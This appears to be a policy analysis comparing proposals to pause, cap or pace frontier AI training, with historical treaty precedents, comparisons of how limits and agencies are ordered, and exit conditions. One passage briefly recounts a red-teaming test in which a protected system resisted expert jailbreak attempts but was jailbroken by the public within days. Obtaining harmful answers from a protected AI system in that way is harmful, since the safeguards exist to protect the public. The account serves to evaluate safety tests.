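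Nuclear testing is a better match for the politics, since a few rival governments each feared that another would gain a decisive advantage. How well it matches on detection depends on the limit. Instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A compute ceiling of about 10^26 FLOP would be somewhat like the 1963 treaty, because satellites can help enforce it. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would be more like a ban on underground tests. A ban on research into algorithms would be more like the Biological Weapons Convention, because the forbidden work can take place in an ordinary building.

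Germline editing involves thousands of clinics, more than there are companies training frontier AI, but little money depends on it. Most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. People who want more capable AI have no such substitute, although existing models would meet some of the demand if a limit left them in use.

The June order is the only one of these cases that involves AI, but it differs from a hard limit because it didn't restrict training and applied to only one company under one government. It shows that the United States can get a finished model off the market in an evening if the developer controls every copy. It offers little guidance on stopping a training run abroad or recalling a model that people have downloaded.

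### Which side the cases support

The Biological Weapons Convention gives the strongest support to the fear of acting too early. It was agreed without inspectors and never gained them, so it restrained the country that kept its word but not the Soviet Union, which built biological weapons. The treaty's defenders can reply that it helped make these weapons disreputable, and that the Soviet Union might have built them without it. These points suggest the treaty did some good, but they should not much reassure anyone who believes that a single secret AI project could be fatal.

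The June order supports the same fear for a different reason. The government acted quickly on a danger that the public evidence suggests was minor, and the tool it had available harmed many people who posed no threat. Rasser, though, concludes that Congress should create a review body with proper emergency powers, because officials without one will use whatever powers they have. On that reading, the order is a reason to build institutions soon. It doesn't show that a limit designed in advance, with a public standard and milder remedies, would have gone as badly.

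The recombinant DNA moratorium is the best evidence for acting before institutions exist, because the committee and the rules followed within two years. The gain-of-function pause also led to a review procedure, but it is weaker evidence because the funding agency and its advisers already existed and still took three years to produce one. Both limits were narrow, and officials or scientists had the job of writing the rules that would replace them. Nobody has that job under the American ban on germline editing, which may be why the ban has lasted for a decade without a review.

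The nuclear testing moratorium can be used to argue for or against acting early. Opponents can point to its collapse and the record year of testing that followed. Supporters can reply that nearly three years without tests by the main powers were worth having, and that the negotiations begun in 1958 led to a treaty that has lasted more than 60 years. The treaty also worked without an international inspectorate, but only because the negotiators gave up on banning tests they could not detect.

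## Ordering the steps and deciding how a limit ends

Most plans for limiting AI include both a limit and an institution to run it. They differ in which comes first, and therefore in who is worse off if the institution is late. Developers have to wait for the institution if the limit comes first, but otherwise they can keep training until it is ready.

### Limit first

The Sanders–Casar bill would impose its pause before creating a new federal agency to regulate AI, and end it once the agency was running and had "established clear rules and model review processes". Sanders and Casar's summary gives no deadline for either step, so the pause could last one year or ten. The pause would bind only developers under American law, while the government sought a worldwide ban on superintelligence through agreements, allies and export controls.

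Miotti proposed the same order for a treaty. States would first accept the compute thresholds and build their own means of enforcing them. Under Article 6, they would then negotiate in good faith to create an international organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. A promise to negotiate doesn't guarantee a result. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has included a similar promise about disarmament since 1970, but the nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons.

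Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would be partly meant to show China that the United States is serious (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. This pause could end without a new agency, but somebody would have to decide that the talks had failed. American companies would have a reason to declare failure early, and China would have a reason to prolong the talks while its laboratories caught up.

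A California bill introduced on 8 December 2026 would limit AI research long before independent checks on compliance began. Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), both rules would start on 1 April 2027. In July 2027, a state office would get wider powers to slow AI progress, but independent checks of the developers' figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

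Until then, the regulator could not audit the figures, and each developer could choose how to measure its own compute. The bill also leaves blank the size of the cap and the length of the wait. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of its sponsoring organisations, support it anyway and hope it could gain about a year. They consider that estimate "quite optimistic", partly because companies could avoid both rules by doing their research with models trained on less than 10^25 FLOP.

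### Stages and triggers

Scher and colleagues treat their 2025 treaty draft as an end goal because they see no political will for it today. In Appendix C, they set out stages leading to the full agreement. Some of the order follows from how the parts of the agreement depend on one another. Officials have to gather AI chips at monitored sites before anyone can check what the chips are running. Inspectors would then need physical access until engineers had developed tamper-resistant devices that could do some of the checking.

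Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Executive Council could modify the text, and the technical body would update thresholds and standards. If either the United States or China lost interest, the later stages would stop. A staged plan also has to advance faster than chips spread and training methods improve.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would pause AI only after safety institutes find that the risks have become unacceptable, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* In the version by Scholefield and colleagues, any model above a compute threshold would first trigger audits of the model and of its developer's security and management. Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and several others already have such institutes or similar bodies, so the treaty could start with existing staff.

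The weakness is the trigger, because training would continue while the institutes looked for evidence that a risk was unacceptable. A proposal by Cass-Beggs and others, reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, would reverse that default. Once a system crossed an "unacceptable risk" threshold, its development would stay illegal until adequate safety and control mechanisms were available, so a lack of evidence would prolong the ban.

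### Building the means to pause

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that companies and countries might need to "buy time", but that none of them wants to slow down alone and the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

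The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement does not ask for a pause, so people who disagree about whether to pause could all sign it. For the same reason, it does not specify what evidence should lead governments to use the tools or who would decide. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

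Barnett's preparatory steps, such as locating chips and improving ways to monitor them, would supply many of these tools. But Barnett expects governments would also need some restrictions on research to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. Tools that only track hardware would therefore support a short pause better than a long one.

### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for progressively stronger government powers during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks.

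In 2025, Amodei supported only transparency laws, reasoning that rules written before the risks were clear might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding tests, but still wanted to leave stronger measures for later. By September he had changed his mind about the pace, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he called for companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had been advancing "drastically" faster since about the summer.

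In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The government could also stop a training run, whereas the June proposal covered only releases.

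A qualified agency would pace frontier development by blocking models whose capabilities had advanced further than their safety and security. In September, Amodei also considered capping the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. According to Parekh's second *AI* post (2026), Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. The agency would have to follow a defined procedure, which could prevent another unexplained order like the one that shut down two of Anthropic's models in June.

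Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But in about five months he moved from asking for power over releases to asking for power over training, and he wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act. If legislators add each power only when the evidence demands it, the law may always be at least one step behind the evidence. Amodei's approach would be safer if the first law contained the stronger powers and specified when the agency could use them.

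Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety work can continue. It also postponed the first training phase of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days wholly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days roughly 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

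### Principles before law

Britain wants international agreement on principles before it writes its own AI law. It will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly
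- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is seeking international agreement first, despite pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight at home. The government plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Lord Browne proposes the reverse order, in which Britain would ban superintelligence first and then recruit other countries.

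A country could accept all four guardrails and keep training larger models, because none of them is a limit. That should make the compact easier to sign, but Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the compact still needs the United States and China.

To protect the ozone layer, governments first committed to research in the Vienna Convention of 1985, which set no binding cuts, and then added cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, so an AI agreement may need restrictions from the start. If the compact took all of 2027 and a binding agreement took another two years, limits would begin around the end of 2029.

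### The sequences side by side

| Sequence | What must exist on the first day | If the institution is late or never comes | Who can lift the limit | Timing risk it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar pause | A law, and courts to enforce it | The pause continues | The agency, by finishing its rules, or Congress | Stopping too early or for too long |
| Miotti's treaty | Signatures and national enforcement | Each state polices itself | The member states | Relying on a limit that rivals secretly break |
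| Staged 2025 draft | Agreement on the first stage | The later stages wait | The United States and China together | Danger arriving before the last stage |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Institutes that can judge the risk | Nobody can order a pause | Probably the same institutes | Recognising the danger too late |
| Tools for pausing | Money and staff to develop them | Governments have to improvise | Nobody yet, as there is no limit | Having the tools but not using them in time |
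| Amodei's law | An agency and qualified testers | Only the waiting period can apply | The agency | Slowing down too little or too late |
| Manchester Compact | Agreed principles | The principles stay voluntary | Nobody yet, as there is no limit | Binding law arriving too late |

Of these, only the Sanders–Casar pause would last longer if an institution were missing. Under most of the others, developers could keep training until the institution existed, so companies that dislike the limit would have no reason to hurry. But the Sanders–Casar bill would give people who want a permanent ban a reason to delay the agency. Finke similarly argues that exit conditions have to work even when some people try to meet them dishonestly and others try to keep the limit after AI has become safe.

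### How earlier treaties end

Finke surveyed eight international agreements on weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None includes a test for whether it has achieved its purpose and can end. Most of their exit rules cover members that want to leave before that purpose is achieved. START was to last 15 years, with optional five-year extensions. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests.

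Several countries used these exits to build what the treaties restricted. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty and then expanded its fleet. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to develop missile defences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. A country that left an AI agreement would probably want to train a larger model.

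Finke looks for four properties in an exit condition. The most important is accuracy, meaning that the condition is met only when the risks have fallen. Next, it should leave governments enough freedom that they are willing to sign and stay. Finke ranks this second because he assumes that members can't physically stop one another's training, so a government that feels trapped may break the agreement. Third, everyone should be able to verify whether the condition has been met. Fourth, a similar condition should have worked before.

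No single condition for ending a limit scores well on every criterion. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but its accuracy is low. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is a highly accurate condition but has no good precedent. An absence of AI incidents would be easy to observe, but models held below a ceiling might cause no incidents even if larger ones would. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

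Finke therefore recommends deferring the decision. The compute ceiling would apply immediately and last for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and the member states would have to accept them. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

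The notice period is based on how fast a country outside the agreement could catch up. The quickest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond. But a member could also spend those four months building one, since a compute ceiling doesn't forbid construction, and start training on the day it left. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

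The five-year period gives the new organisation time to work, but the ceiling would limit capabilities less as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a model trained at the ceiling after five years would match one trained today with 243 times as much compute. The organisation would have to write conditions that suited those models, unless the agreement also restricted research or lowered the ceiling.

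### A date, a standard or a vote

A sunset date fails when it arrives before the danger has passed. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can install chips, gather data and prepare their largest training run for the following day. Companies and governments also know when to lobby against renewal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed only one extension. The two governments extended it in 2021, and Russia later suspended its participation. The treaty expired in 2026, when both countries still had thousands of warheads.

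A safety standard can fail because nobody can meet it or because developers meet it without making AI safe. Scher and colleagues would require, among other things, an established scientific consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. A careful government would want to know whether these conditions had been met, but a few respected sceptics could prevent a consensus, and many governments would hesitate to create a joint project that might become more powerful than they are.

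A narrower test is easier to apply but also easier to pass by luck. Finke describes a safety test in which paid experts together spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers to ten questions. None succeeded on all ten. The developers then opened the system to the public, and within five days several people had gotten harmful answers to every question. A regulator who had lifted a limit after the first test would have had to reverse the decision in less than a week.

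OpenAI's Pachocki suggested basing a limit on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit, because it leaves out the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could use that later training to make its models far more capable without breaking the limit.

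Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They think a loss limit would still be better than nothing, and harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case. But the limit would only define where developers stop, and somebody would still have to define the milestone for understanding and monitoring AI that would allow them to continue.

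A vote lets governments weigh evidence that no formula can capture, but the result depends on what happens if they disagree. Finke assumes an agreement among 33 governments, those of China and the members of NATO. If each had an independent 98% chance of supporting an extension, the chance that all 33 would support it would be 51%. A rule that requires unanimity to extend the limit would therefore end it about half the time, even though nearly every government wanted to keep it. If lifting the limit required unanimity instead, one government could keep it in place after AI had become safe.

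Finke's recommendation combines a date, a standard and a vote, so the default matters there too. If an extension requires every member's consent, a government that wants to resume training can reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to end. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of members could be enough. A drafter could also avoid an abrupt end by having the ceiling rise tenfold at a time, with a review between steps. Developers would still gain from blocking agreement, but much less than if the whole limit disappeared at once.

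### A two-year ceiling with a late agency

Suppose legislators pass a law on 1 January 2027 that provides for a two-year compute ceiling and an agency to run it. They expect the agency to open in January 2028, but it opens in January 2029. In July 2028 researchers find strong evidence that the next generation of models could be dangerous.

| Sequence | Planned ceiling | Ceiling with the late agency | Position in July 2028 |
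|---|---|---|---|
| Limit first, with a fixed term | 2027–2028 | 2027–2028 | In force, but nobody checks it |
| Limit first, until the agency has rules | 2027–2028 | 2027–2029 | In force, but nobody checks it |
| Staged, with the ceiling after the agency | 2028–2029 | 2029–2030 | Not yet in force |
| Triggered by evidence of danger | July 2028 to June 2030 | 2029–2030 | Evidence, but nobody to order a pause |
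| Tools first | From 2028, if the government chooses | From 2029, if the government chooses | No reliable way to check a pause |
| Power to block | Any dangerous run from 2028 | Any dangerous run from 2029 | Only the waiting period applies |
| Principles first | None | None | Voluntary principles at most |

The fixed-term ceiling would expire just as the agency opened, so developers could train without restriction before the agency had written any rules. If the ceiling had to last until the rules were ready, and the agency needed a year to write them, the pause would run for three years instead of two. Developers would probably spend part of the extra year lobbying for repeal.

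Delaying the ceiling until the agency is in place would mean starting it at a much higher level. Effective compute at the frontier has recently grown about fifteenfold a year, and at that pace it would reach 15 times today's level in January 2028 and 225 times in January 2029. If a ceiling were instead set immediately at today's frontier and efficiency improved threefold a year, better methods alone would raise the best legal models to about nine times today's level by January 2029.

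That comparison assumes developers obey a ceiling nobody checks. Large American companies probably would, because thousands of employees could report a violation and their biggest data centres are hard to hide. A rival government might not, in which case the early ceiling would restrain American companies for two years while the rival continued. This order therefore suits a national law better than a treaty.

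The triggered pause would lose less time than the staged ceiling, because it was not due to start until July 2028. The agency would open six months later, by which time the frontier would have advanced nearly fourfold. Amodei's law could still require developers to observe the waiting period, since a statute can set its length without an agency, but nobody could stop the dangerous training run itself.

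A drafter can specify in the law what happens if the agency opens late. If it has not opened six months after its due date, a staged ceiling could take effect anyway, with developers reporting their own compute. In the example, the ceiling would begin in July 2028, when the frontier would be about 58 times today's level rather than 225 times. For a limit that takes effect before the agency opens, the law could require legislators to vote on whether to continue the limit if the agency is still not running after a set time. Legislators would have to defend a longer pause in public, and neither the companies nor supporters of a permanent ban could get their way just by keeping the agency closed.
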